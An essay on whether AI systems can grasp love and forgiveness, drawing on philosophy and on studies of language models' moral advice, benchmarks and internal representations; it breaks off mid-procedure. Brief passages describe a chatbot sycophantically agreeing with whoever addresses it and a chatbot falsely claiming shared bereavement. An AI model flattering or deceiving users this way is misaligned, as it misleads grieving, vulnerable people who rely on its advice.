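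Psychopaths are a poor guide to a machine that feels nothing, because they do have feelings. In a prison interview, a psychopathic sex offender explained why he had not felt for his victims. He knew they were frightened, but he had been frightened himself, "and it wasn't unpleasant". He judged their fear by his own and got it badly wrong. A system with no experiences could not misjudge others' fear by its own, because it would have none, but it could learn that fear is bad only from other people's words.

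## Love and forgiveness as test cases

Pope Leo says that AI systems do not know love from within and know nothing of forgiveness. A system might fall short with each concept for a different reason, because people usually learn what love is by loving someone, whereas forgiving is something a person does in response to a wrong. Both concepts matter in the case of Helen, who had been married to Martin for thirty years when a drunk driver hit their car, killed him and damaged her hip so badly that she will always limp. The driver has pleaded guilty and written to her to apologise. Helen types the story into a chatbot and asks whether she should forgive him. Whoever answers her needs some idea of what she has lost and of what forgiving is.

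### Theories of love

Philosophers who write about love usually mean loving a particular person for that person's own sake, unlike loving chocolate or skiing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) sorts their theories into four overlapping types. Someone who had never loved anybody could probably learn all these theories, but what they would still lack depends on which theory is true.

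According to union theories, people who love each other form a "we", or at least want to. Robert Nozick thought that lovers pool their well-being, so that what is bad for one is bad for the other, and also give up some of their rights to decide things alone. In one of his examples, a man finds something interesting to read and leaves it for his partner, because it is enough if one of them reads it. Critics reply that if each lover's interests simply become the other's, neither can sacrifice anything for the other. Marilyn Friedman's milder version compares a couple to a federation, whose members act together for many purposes but remain separate people. An outsider can learn all this from books, but a chatbot could not form such a union unless it had a well-being of its own to pool, and nobody knows whether any chatbot has one.

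Harry Frankfurt thought love was mainly a matter of the will. On his view, to love someone is to have stable motives that guide and limit what one does for her sake, and feelings are less important. If he is right, a machine without feelings could conceivably love a person, provided that it pursued her good for its own sake and would not accept anyone else as a substitute for her. Training may give a chatbot a settled tendency to be helpful, but it would help anyone else in the same way, so it seems to lack the attachment to one person that love requires.

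Some critics think Frankfurt's theory leaves out too much. Neera Badhwar objects that concern for someone's welfare cannot explain how love outlasts death. Helen still loves Martin, although nothing she does can benefit him now. Frankfurt's defenders can answer that her desire to help him has become a wish that she could. Kyla Ebels-Duggan worries that someone could satisfy the theory by deciding what was good for Helen and arranging it without consulting her, which would be disrespectful. One might have the same worry about a machine designed to look after people's welfare.

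For David Velleman, love is a response to dignity, a value every person has, which means that no one can be replaced by another without loss. Dignity requires at least respect. Love is an optional further response in which we drop our emotional defences against someone and so become vulnerable to them. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be circular. The natural explanation for why Helen should be upset by Martin's failures and not by a stranger's is that she loves Martin, but Velleman has already used her vulnerability to him to explain what her love is. Whether or not the theory is right, a system with no emotional defences to drop could understand it and still be unable to love in Velleman's sense.

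Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that the reason for loving someone is a relationship with that person, such as being his wife, sister or friend. To love Martin is to value him and the marriage for their own sake. This explains why Helen would not have exchanged him for a stranger with the same good qualities. A chatbot that stored years of conversations with Helen would have some kind of history with her. But storing a history is different from valuing it, and using a product is probably not the sort of relationship Kolodny had in mind. Irving Singer held, by contrast, that lovers create value rather than respond to it, and give the beloved importance regardless of his worth. That makes it hard to see how anyone could love for good or bad reasons.

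Other philosophers classify love as an emotion, or as a pattern of many emotions over time. Annette Baier described it as a special kind of emotional interdependence. Helen, for example, could be amused when Martin embarrassed himself at a party, because he had let her and almost nobody else laugh at him in that way. If love is such a pattern, no feeling at a single moment would be enough for it. But it is hard to say which patterns count as love. People with severe depression may lose their usual feelings for their families, but we do not normally conclude that they have stopped loving them.

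After surveying two decades of this work, Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, concludes that love always consists in valuing someone as a particular individual, and that there are several kinds of love because people can do this in several ways. If he is right, someone can know one kind of love from within but not another. Helen knows a long marriage from within, but if she and Martin had no children, she does not know a parent's love that way. Leo's claim must therefore be about particular kinds of love or about something they all share.

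### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch, a novelist and philosopher, suggested what the kinds of love might share. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, sometimes rude and always tiresomely childish, though she hides this behind perfect manners. Murdoch adds that the couple may have emigrated, or the wife may have died, so the mother-in-law has no chance to treat her differently. The mother-in-law tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her son's wife as refreshingly simple and youthful rather than vulgar and childish.

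Murdoch thought the mother-in-law had done something morally important, although nobody else could have noticed it. Murdoch called it attention, a term she took from Simone Weil, by which she meant looking at an individual justly and lovingly. On this view, love is partly a way of finding out what someone is like, and the usual obstacle is selfishness. A mother-in-law who adopted a flattering picture of her son's wife because she wanted a nice family would not be attending to her either.

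If Murdoch is right, someone who cannot attend to people in this way will misjudge them as well as lack a feeling. This supports part of what Leo says, but a machine might be able to do something similar. Suppose Helen complains to the chatbot that her daughter-in-law was cold at the funeral. The chatbot might point out that the young woman was organising lunch for sixty people and may have been trying not to cry. If that is true, it is a fairer description than Helen's. The chatbot has no jealousy to overcome, but training on people's ratings can give a model a different fault, a tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. A model that agreed with Helen, and an hour later agreed with the daughter-in-law that Helen was impossible to please, would not have paid proper attention to either of them.

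According to We Over Me's *What AI reveals about intelligence, love and humanity*, the theologian Jordan Wales draws on Augustine to make the bolder claim that we fully understand a thing only by loving it for what it is. In mathematics, for example, a pupil can follow the rules for borrowing and carrying without seeing what they are about. The symbols came to mean something to Wales only when he learned calculus and saw its beauty. But many accountants understand tax law without loving it. The claim is more plausible about people, partly because people tell more to those who love them. That gives Helen's sister an advantage over a stranger, though many people also tell chatbots things they would never tell their sisters.

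### Someone who has read everything about love

Murdoch's example concerns how people see one another, but Leo's phrase "from within" also suggests that there is something it is like to feel love. In a 1982 thought experiment, Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

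Suppose Mary has read everything written about love, from novels to brain studies, but has never loved anybody. When she falls in love, she says she had no idea it was like this. It seems to follow that reading could not teach her what love is. A language model would be at a greater disadvantage, because Mary has at least been lonely and homesick, while the model may never have felt anything.

One reply, from Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis, is that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact, like someone who learns to ride a bicycle after reading about it. She can now imagine being in love, remember it, and recognise it when it happens again. These abilities may help her guess how Helen feels coming home to an empty house. But people can often make up for a missing ability, as a colour-blind decorator does by reading paint labels. If Mary had read enough widows' diaries, she might have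 guessed just as well before she fell in love.

Earl Conee objected that these abilities are not what Mary gains. While she is staring at the tomato, she knows what red looks like, even if she has no visual imagination and will forget the colour within a minute. He thought that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience itself, much as someone who knows every fact about Lisbon still doesn't know Lisbon until they go there. This view seems closest to what Leo means. It implies that a model trained on text lacks something Helen has, but not that it lacks any concept or is ignorant of any truth about love.

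A third reply is that Mary had the concept all along. Derek Ball and Michael Tye both argued in 2009 that people can share concepts of experience by deferring to one another. Tyler Burge's patient, for example, had the concept of arthritis although he misunderstood it. Before she falls in love, Mary can wonder what being in love is like, and afterwards she can say that she has found out what she used to wonder about. She could hardly say this if she had been unable to think about love before. This is a strong argument that she had the concept, but it doesn't show that she understood it well. It also applies to a language model only if the model can defer to people who know better, which is uncertain.

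These replies make it doubtful that anyone must have loved to have the concept of love. They still leave Mary with a real gain, which would sometimes make her wiser. But seeing red takes only a second, and she would learn little about thirty years of marriage from a month of infatuation. Having loved also doesn't guarantee that someone understands love. A husband who reads his wife's messages every night may love her and still be badly mistaken about how to love someone well. A friend who has only read about such marriages might be able to explain the mistake to him.

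### Crockett and the embodied view

Some critics of AI doubt that people learn to be good by reading. In *What AI Can't Know*, a December 2026 essay for the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar, the psychologist M. J. Crockett argues that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, and that people pass it on in person. Some Buddhist teachers are now paying companies to build digital avatars of them, but Crockett writes that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot". Crockett had lain in the grass with their teacher, Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Crockett was distracted that day, and worried for weeks afterwards about having wasted what might have been their last moments together.

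Crockett's lesson that day would be hard to learn from a book. Everybody knows that their teachers will die, but that is different from noticing that you aren't listening to a teacher who may be dead within a week. Training on people's ratings also corrects a model's behaviour, but the model does not stand to lose the person who corrects it.

Crockett also made a scientific argument in a talk, which Ross (2026) reports in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*. Psychologists often study people through computer tasks that remove the context, the participants' identities and most of what they do with their bodies. To measure generosity, for example, researchers may give someone ten dollars and ask whether she wants to share it with an anonymous stranger. Crockett calls this a "narrow sliver" of generosity. The task leaves out the friend who sits with Helen after the funeral and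 knows that an offer of money would embarrass her. If a model gave the same answers as people in the ten-dollar task, that would therefore be very little evidence that it grasps generosity.

MacCleery (2026), in *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*, cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes that mediates emotion. Many of these patients could still weigh evidence and explain the trade-offs between their options, but could not reach a decision or made bad ones. This suggests that people need feelings to decide well. It is weaker evidence about machines, which may choose in some other way, as a chess program does. But these cases do show that someone can explain a choice fluently and still choose badly, which is a good reason not to judge a chatbot by its fluency.

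A difficulty for the embodied view is that people often understand griefs they have never had. A hospice nurse of twenty-five who has never lost anyone close to her may still know better than Helen's widowed neighbour when to talk to Helen and when to leave her alone. Crockett could reply that the nurse learned this from being with dying people and their families, and that she has been frightened and lonely herself. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. Perhaps the nurse imagines Helen's grief in the same way, from similar experiences, while a system that has never felt anything has none to draw on.

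This is a good reply about imagining grief. But imagination also misleads people, as when a friend whose dog has died tells Helen that he knows exactly how she feels. The nurse avoids this mistake because hundreds of families have told her how their losses differed. People also write such accounts down, and a model can learn from them. So the embodied view seems right that experience gives people a way to gain moral knowledge that machines may lack, but it has not shown that experience is the only way.

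Words don't become empty because the writer is somewhere else, either. In a comment on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's post about an earlier article by Crockett, Jason D'Cruz mentions the letters of Heloise and Abelard, which are no less loving for being on paper. But Heloise and Abelard were lovers before they wrote them, so the letters show that people can express love in writing, not that they can learn it that way.

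### What Helen would be doing if she forgave him

Forgiveness raises more questions than love does, because it depends on who has wronged whom as well as on what people feel. Most philosophers begin with resentment, the anger of someone who believes another person has wronged her. In 1962, P. F. Strawson described resentment as a reaction to being shown too little goodwill, and thought that forgiving meant forswearing it. *Third-Party Forgiveness* attributes the most influential definition of recent decades, the forswearing of resentment, to Jeffrie Murphy's interpretation of Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop. Butler himself may have required less of forgiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, he thought it excluded revenge but not lasting anger in proportion to the wrong.

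In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), Murphy and Jean Hampton discuss what could justify giving up resentment. Murphy thought that a wrongdoer sends his victim a message, roughly that he counts and she does not. Someone who forgives too readily may seem to accept the message, so a victim with self-respect needs a good reason to forgive, such as the wrongdoer's repentance. Hampton thought that forgiving a wrongdoer involves coming to see him as decent rather than rotten. This seems too demanding, since Helen could presumably forgive the driver for the crash and still think him a bad man in other ways.

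*Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (Hieronymi, 2001) gives the most detailed account of how resentment can end without pretence. Helen has to go on believing that the driver did something seriously wrong, that people can expect better of him, and that nobody ought to treat her like that. But these beliefs make her angry, so it is hard to see how she could keep them and stop resenting him. Hieronymi argues that resentment also depends on a fourth belief, that the past wrong still makes a threatening claim. As long as nobody has condemned it, the crash stands as a claim that it is acceptable to treat Helen this way, and her resentment is a protest against that claim. If the driver sincerely condemns what he did, he withdraws the claim, and she can stop protesting without giving up the other three beliefs.

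On this account, Helen would not forgive the driver by taking a pill that removed her anger, because she would not have changed her mind. Pitying him would not be enough either, since she could still resent him. Hieronymi thinks that the driver cannot cancel the meaning of the crash by himself, so Helen must accept his change of heart for it to count fully. In forgiving him, Helen also agrees to live with the damage, including her limp and Martin's absence, without demanding anything more. Other philosophers find this too strict. Luke Russell sees nothing incoherent in a forgiveness pill, and therapists often advise people to forgive for the sake of their own happiness. Philosophers do not even agree about what resentment is (Warmke 2015). Some think that it aims at hurting the wrongdoer, while Hieronymi takes it to be a protest.

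Brandon Warmke's own theory is that forgiving, in the central cases, is an act that changes what people owe each other, like making a promise or cancelling a debt. If Helen tells the driver that she forgives him, she releases him from having to go on apologising and takes on an obligation to stop blaming him. If she then rang him on every anniversary to call him a murderer, she would wrong him. The theory explains why the words "I forgive you" matter so much to those who hear them. It is harder to apply to someone who forgives the dead or never tells anyone, or to someone who says the words sincerely and finds a week later that she is as angry as ever. Some of its supporters accept that people can also forgive through a change of feeling alone.

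Several other responses to the driver are easy to confuse with forgiveness. If somebody had secretly put vodka in his orange juice, Helen might excuse him, deciding that he was not to blame and that there was nothing to forgive. If a head injury erased her memory of the crash, she would forget the wrong without forgiving it. Her brother-in-law, who says that everyone drives home after a few drinks, is condoning what the driver did. Charles Griswold, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people also condone things they disapprove of by looking the other way.

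Only officials can grant pardon or mercy in the legal sense. A head of state may cancel the driver's punishment and a judge may reduce it, but Helen can do neither, and they cannot forgive him on her behalf. She could still forgive him after he had served his whole sentence, when there was no punishment left to spare him. Most philosophers think she could do so without ever agreeing to meet him. They disagree more about whether she could forgive him and still want him to go to prison. *In Defence of Unconditional Forgiveness*, by Garrard and McNaughton, says she could, on the view that forgiveness is compatible with both blame and punishment. Others say that a victim who goes on punishing a person has not really forgiven them.

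### Understanding forgiveness and being able to forgive

A system might understand forgiveness without being able to judge when it is fitting, and it might do both without being able to forgive anybody. If Hieronymi is right, understanding forgiveness largely means seeing how an apology can remove the reason for resentment while the act remains wrong, which one can do without resenting anyone. For Hieronymi, judging that someone has wronged you differs from resenting it in the way that agreeing that something is dangerous differs from fearing it. A person who is never afraid of heights can still see that a ladder is unsafe, though she may not realise how hard it is for somebody else to climb down.

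Judging whether forgiveness is fitting requires knowing a good deal about the person concerned. *Forgiveness and the Significance of Wrongs* argues that feelings such as resentment are fitting only when someone's blameworthiness matters to you because of your relationship to it. The driver's guilt matters to Helen in a way that it does not to a stranger who reads about the crash. To answer her, a chatbot would therefore have to find out about her marriage, the apology and how the people around her have responded, because general principles about drunk driving would not be enough. Hieronymi suggests that strong support from a community may even allow a victim to forgive someone who has not repented, because other people are then affirming that the act was wrong.

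Even if forgiveness would be fitting, that doesn't mean Helen must forgive. She would be taking on damage that someone else caused, and, as Hieronymi says, the person who caused it has little standing to ask this of her. A chatbot that told her she had a duty to forgive would be claiming knowledge that most philosophers don't have.

The chatbot itself cannot forgive the driver, however well it understands forgiveness, because it lacks standing. Standing here means being in a position to forgive at all, rightly or wrongly. If a friend announced that she had forgiven the Spanish Inquisition for torturing heretics, we would wonder whether she knew what forgiving was. On the strictest view, only the victim has standing. Helen could then forgive the driver for injuring her, and perhaps for taking her husband from her, but not for what he did to Martin. Some philosophers also grant standing to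 people with a close tie to the victim, or with a special commitment to fighting that kind of wrong, because the wrong matters to such people personally. It is hard to see how it could matter personally to a chatbot.

A company could also build an avatar of Martin from his emails, and the avatar could write to the driver that Martin forgives him. At best, this would be forgiveness by proxy, which philosophers already have doubts about when surviving relatives attempt it, because nobody can be sure what the victim would have wanted and the relatives may disagree. Even if the avatar accurately predicts that Martin would have forgiven the driver, it doesn't follow that he has.

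Wrongs against the chatbot itself are a harder case. Suppose Helen swears at it and apologises the next day, and it replies "I forgive you". If forgiveness is a change in resentment, the reply is true only if the chatbot could have resented what she said, and there is no good evidence that it could. On Warmke's theory, the chatbot would have to release Helen from a debt to itself, which is possible only if she could owe it an apology. A bank's software can cancel a customer's debt without feeling anything, but it acts with the bank's authority, and the customer owes the money to the bank. Whether Helen could owe the chatbot an apology depends on whether its interests count for their own sake, which no test of how well it understands forgiveness could settle.

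Forgiveness therefore differs from most decisions that people worry about delegating. Helen could not delegate this one even to her wisest friend, who might understand forgiveness much better than she does.

### A good answer to Helen

The chatbot cannot forgive the driver on Helen's behalf, but it can advise her. Suppose she copies the driver's letter into the conversation: "I am so sorry about the accident. I was under terrible pressure at work that week, and I think about you every day. I hope you can forgive me, so that we can both find some peace." Different parts of a good answer require different kinds of grasp.

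| Part of the answer | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Explaining that to forgive him is not to excuse him or to ask for a lighter sentence | Verbal command |
| Noticing what the letter leaves out | Application |
| Not offering forgiveness in Martin's name | Application |
| Staying on Helen's side when she would rather hear something else | Care, or training with the same effect |
| Telling her truthfully "I lost my husband too" | Acquaintance |

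Application matters most in judging the letter. It calls the crash an accident, comes close to offering work as an excuse, and mentions neither the drink nor Martin. The driver's distress may be real, but Hieronymi points out that a person can feel painful remorse and still apologise for the wrong thing, and that the victim may then reasonably explain the mistake instead of forgiving him. A system with only verbal command might praise the letter because it contains the word "sorry". Calling the letter worthless would be equally crude, because people who are ashamed often write badly. If Helen wants to write back at all, the chatbot could suggest that she ask him exactly what he is sorry for.

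Suppose he replies that he drank five pints, knew he was drunk, drove anyway to save the taxi fare, and killed her husband. He has now condemned what she resents. A good adviser would tell Helen that she has a new reason to forgive him, but that she may still need time or decide against it. It would add that forgiving him does not mean trusting him with a car. Hieronymi explains that to accept his apology as sincere, Helen needs to believe only that he does not now intend to drive drunk again, not that he never will.

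It is less clear whether the answer requires care. Helen might tell the chatbot that her son is tired of hearing about the crash and wants her to forgive the man and be done with it, then ask it to agree that she is being selfish. Someone who cared about her would hesitate before agreeing. A badly trained model might agree at once, while a better-trained one might ask her what she wants, whether or not it cares about her. Good training may be an adequate substitute for care in a single reply. It is a less certain substitute over months of conversation, because Helen will raise matters that the developers never thought of, and a system that doesn't care about her has no reason beyond its training to get them right.

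No training could make the last part of the answer true. A woman whose husband died in the same way could tell Helen so, and Helen might take advice from her that she would ignore from anyone else. A chatbot that claimed the same experience would be deceiving her. It can honestly pass on what other widows have written about forgiving or refusing to forgive, and help her find a group where she could meet widows in person.

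## What tests and internal studies show about current systems

Experiments can test how well a chatbot would answer someone like Helen. In the past few years, researchers have asked people to rate models' moral advice, reworded questions to see whether the answers changed, and looked inside models for anything that works like a moral concept. Most of this work concerns verbal command and application of moral concepts, because it is hard to design a test that would show whether a model cares about anything.

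Suppose Ruth, a night nurse, discovers that a colleague signed for hourly checks he never made on a patient. He had fallen asleep on his sixth shift in a row, the patient came to no harm, and he begs her not to report him. Ruth asks a chatbot what to do. Researchers could ask people whether the reply is wise, compare its reasons with a philosopher's, or see whether it changes when Ruth rephrases her question. A model might do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

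### Answers that people rate highly

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports the first experiment of this kind with a modern language model. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Some acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, an undergraduate had written one passage and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, had written the other. The raters were not told that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed.

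The raters preferred GPT-4 on most measures. Of the ten pairs, the average rater called the model's passage more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student's, and agreed with it in about two more. They also thought that its author was fairer, more trustworthy and a better person, but had no preference on compassion. The researchers had chosen the best passages from 68 students and taken GPT-4's first answer each time, so the students' passages were not a weak sample. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written half the passages, 80 per cent of the raters correctly identified the computer's passages more often than not.

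This is good evidence that a model could already use moral language well in 2023. It is weaker evidence of anything else, since it takes little discernment to see that armed robbery is wrong. The student who discussed the robbery wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's phrase sounds more educated, but it doesn't show a better understanding of robbery. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the raters' preference to style.

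Raters' beliefs about machines also affect the results. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people written justifications for choices in a range of scenarios, including whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Participants could tell human from machine 64 per cent of the time with one model and 71 per cent with a slightly newer one. They agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whether or not it had. In dilemmas like the footbridge one, however, they agreed more with the newer model's justifications than with those written by people. The paper came out in August 2026, but both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

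*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions to compare GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

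This result may be unreliable because the raters were members of the public, who may miss subtle mistakes, and because GPT-4o's training text may have included some of the columns. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) addressed both problems. It used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and its raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. When people rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, there was no significant difference between Appiah and GPT-4. When people chose between the two, they preferred the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

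Even a model from 2023 could write advice that experts found about as useful as a leading philosopher's. That is more impressive than explaining why robbery is wrong. However, people who write to a newspaper about a dilemma have usually already noticed what makes it a dilemma and explained it in the letter. Usefulness ratings also don't show whether the adviser missed an important consideration if the rater missed it too.

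### Scoring a model's reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) checks what AI systems miss when they answer 1,000 moral dilemmas. Professional philosophers wrote the scoring guides, or rubrics, which set out in advance what a good answer should contain. Zhu and Lazar (2026) explain in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that each rubric contains 10 to 30 criteria, some of which count for more than others. In Ruth's case, the criteria might include noticing the danger to future patients, taking her colleague's exhaustion into account and not advising her to falsify anything herself. A separate language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion.

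The best models do only moderately well. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored around 70 per cent on a sample of 100 cases. Zhu and Lazar suspected that these scores understated what the models knew, since even a wise friend writing Ruth three paragraphs would leave out many relevant points that the friend knew. So they gave the models the philosophers' own task of writing a rubric for each case, and measured how much of the human rubric it covered.

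| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score for the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the considerations that matter. Oddly, though, Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak models may have nearly as much moral knowledge as strong ones, or the measure may be too lenient, because a long list of standard points about honesty, loyalty and everyone affected would match a good part of almost any rubric. The scores for ordinary answers separate strong models from weak ones much more clearly. They may also better measure what Ruth needs from an adviser, which is the ability to pick out the two or three points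 that should decide the matter.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers had left out. Across 100 cases, GPT-5.4's rubrics included 741 points missing from the human ones, which included 167 points missing from GPT-5.4's. These counts are uncertain because GPT-5.4 itself compared the lists, though Zhu and Lazar counted a point only if an automatic measure of similarity agreed. It is also unclear how many of the extra points were worth making.

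Zhu and Lazar's finding about the philosophers' rubrics is more persuasive. About 44 per cent of these rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general, and when Zhu and Lazar rewrote them to follow it, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. The test therefore caused a large part of the apparent shortfall. RIET Lab reached a similar conclusion about its own small benchmark, on which twelve frontier models scored poorly. Its follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task caused much of the problem.

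This leaves a good case that current models can identify moral considerations, and a weaker one that they can weigh them. Zhu and Lazar themselves claim only partial support for the view that models reach reasonable recommendations. The benchmark also leaves out some of what a good adviser does. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, a group that includes Lazar, complain that most tests present scenarios whose moral features somebody has already highlighted. They divide moral competence into five abilities:

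- identifying the features that matter,
- weighting their importance,
- saying what reasons they provide,
- reaching a coherent judgement, and
- recognising when information is missing.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Ruth hasn't said whether her colleague has done this before, or whether the hospital regularly makes people work six nights in a row. A thoughtful adviser would probably ask. If a model didn't ask, it might write an excellent essay about loyalty and patient safety, satisfy most of a rubric, and still give her bad advice.

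### When irrelevant details change the verdict

A model that understood why Ruth should report her colleague would give the same advice however she phrased the question. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that language models often fail to do this. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting, and most were also biased towards answering "no". A model biased towards "no" might give that answer both when Ruth asks whether she should report her colleague and when she asks whether she should keep quiet. The two answers give opposite advice, but Ruth would probably see only one of them.

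Irrelevant emotional details can have a similar effect. Zhu and Lazar describe a 2026 study in which Shaw and colleagues added such details to moral questions. The additions shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases that were not especially ambiguous. If Ruth mentioned that her cat had died that morning, the chatbot might tell her something different about the colleague.

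Even the labels on the options, which have no moral relevance, can change a model's choice in a moral dilemma. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it must hit one group or another. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but followed them more rigidly. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used the same kind of dilemma and found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice.

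A model can also make consistent errors that a simple comparison with people would miss. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two models, the newer of which was GPT-4o, with 940 people who had rated 60 good, bad and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings were highly correlated with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good or neutral ones as better. Correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three acts at 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 and a model rates them at 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect.

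Models may still have moral concepts despite these results. Wording affects people's judgements too, and two people who share the concept of cruelty can disagree about how bad a cruel act is. But the instability counts against application as Alison Hills describes it, because someone who understands why an act is wrong draws the conclusion from the reasons. A model whose verdict depends on a label is not doing that, at least on that occasion, even if it then gives good reasons.

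These results may soon be out of date, so researchers need tests that they can rerun on every new model. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that generates many short moral stories, varying the kind of moral concern and the social setting, from close relationships to distant ones. It then changes details that should make no moral difference and checks whether the model still identifies the same moral features. This avoids a circularity in other tests, which use one language model to judge another's moral reasoning when nobody has established that the first model can do so. However, consistency is only part of competence, since a model that never identified cruelty would also be perfectly consistent.

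### Telling moral reasoning from a facsimile

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several colleagues brings together many of these criticisms. They distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons), and describe three problems with measuring competence.

The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Ruth's dilemma resembles thousands of published discussions of whistleblowing, so a model could combine their usual points into a good reply without working out what matters in her case. The second problem, moral multidimensionality, is that the right answer depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, and their importance changes with the context. The colleague's exhaustion might excuse a missed check but not a forged signature, and it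 would matter less if it came from a second job he had hidden from the hospital. Testing one consideration at a time would miss such interactions. The third problem, moral pluralism, is that people in different communities disagree about what loyalty to a colleague requires, so a model that serves all of them cannot be judged by one community's answers.

To address these problems, Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial test is designed to expose a facsimile by making it fail, while a confirmatory test looks for evidence of the competence. An adversarial version of Ruth's story might keep everything that makes it look like whistleblowing but add that a doctor had cancelled the hourly checks that evening. The colleague would still have signed for checks he hadn't done, but he would not have put the patient at risk. If the model's advice still dwelt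 on the danger to the patient, that would suggest it was following a familiar script. In a confirmatory test, researchers might ask the model what would change its verdict, then make that change and see whether the verdict changes.

Hills's account of understanding calls for this sort of check. A model that handled hundreds of unfamiliar variations on Ruth's story correctly would have to be working something out. But the sources differ on what a facsimile lacks. Haas and colleagues say in their abstract that it lacks genuine understanding, while *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which takes up their distinction, says that it lacks stable underlying commitments. Enough adversarial tests could establish that a model understands Ruth's situation, but even a model that understood it perfectly might have no commitment to anything, like the nursing-home manager who sees the cruelty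 and does nothing.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also offers a way to measure competence by looking for structural conditions that any coherent set of values would have to meet, rather than by comparing a model with human judges. This has the advantage of not favouring one moral outlook, but it also means that passing would not be enough for most people's idea of moral competence, since a consistently vindictive judge could have coherent values.

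According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, the authors argue that competence matters even when a model's answers are good, because it is probably the best evidence that the model will keep performing well at scale. Someone who wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant cannot test it on every patient in advance. If the model has reached good answers for good reasons, they have more grounds to expect a good answer about the next patient. This argument should appeal even to people who care only about results, because it doesn't assume that understanding has value in itself.

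Another reason to look beyond a system's answers is that people tend to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this tendency linguistic pareidolia in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They point out that better performance could strengthen the impression of a mind, whether or not it is correct. Raters who think a passage's author must be a good person may be responding this way.

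### How to find a moral concept inside a model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model as it processes text. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in these lists. They used Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. (Care here is a subject matter, roughly harm and protection from it, rather than the kind of grasp that the manager lacks.) They studied 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights: seven base models, which had learned only to predict text, and the same seven after further training to follow instructions.

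The procedure for finding a concept is surprisingly simple:

1. The researchers collect about 200 short scenarios that involve harm, and a comparison set, such as 200 that merely break a social convention.
2. They feed each scenario to the model and record its activation at the last token.
3. They average the activations for each set and subtract the second average from the first.
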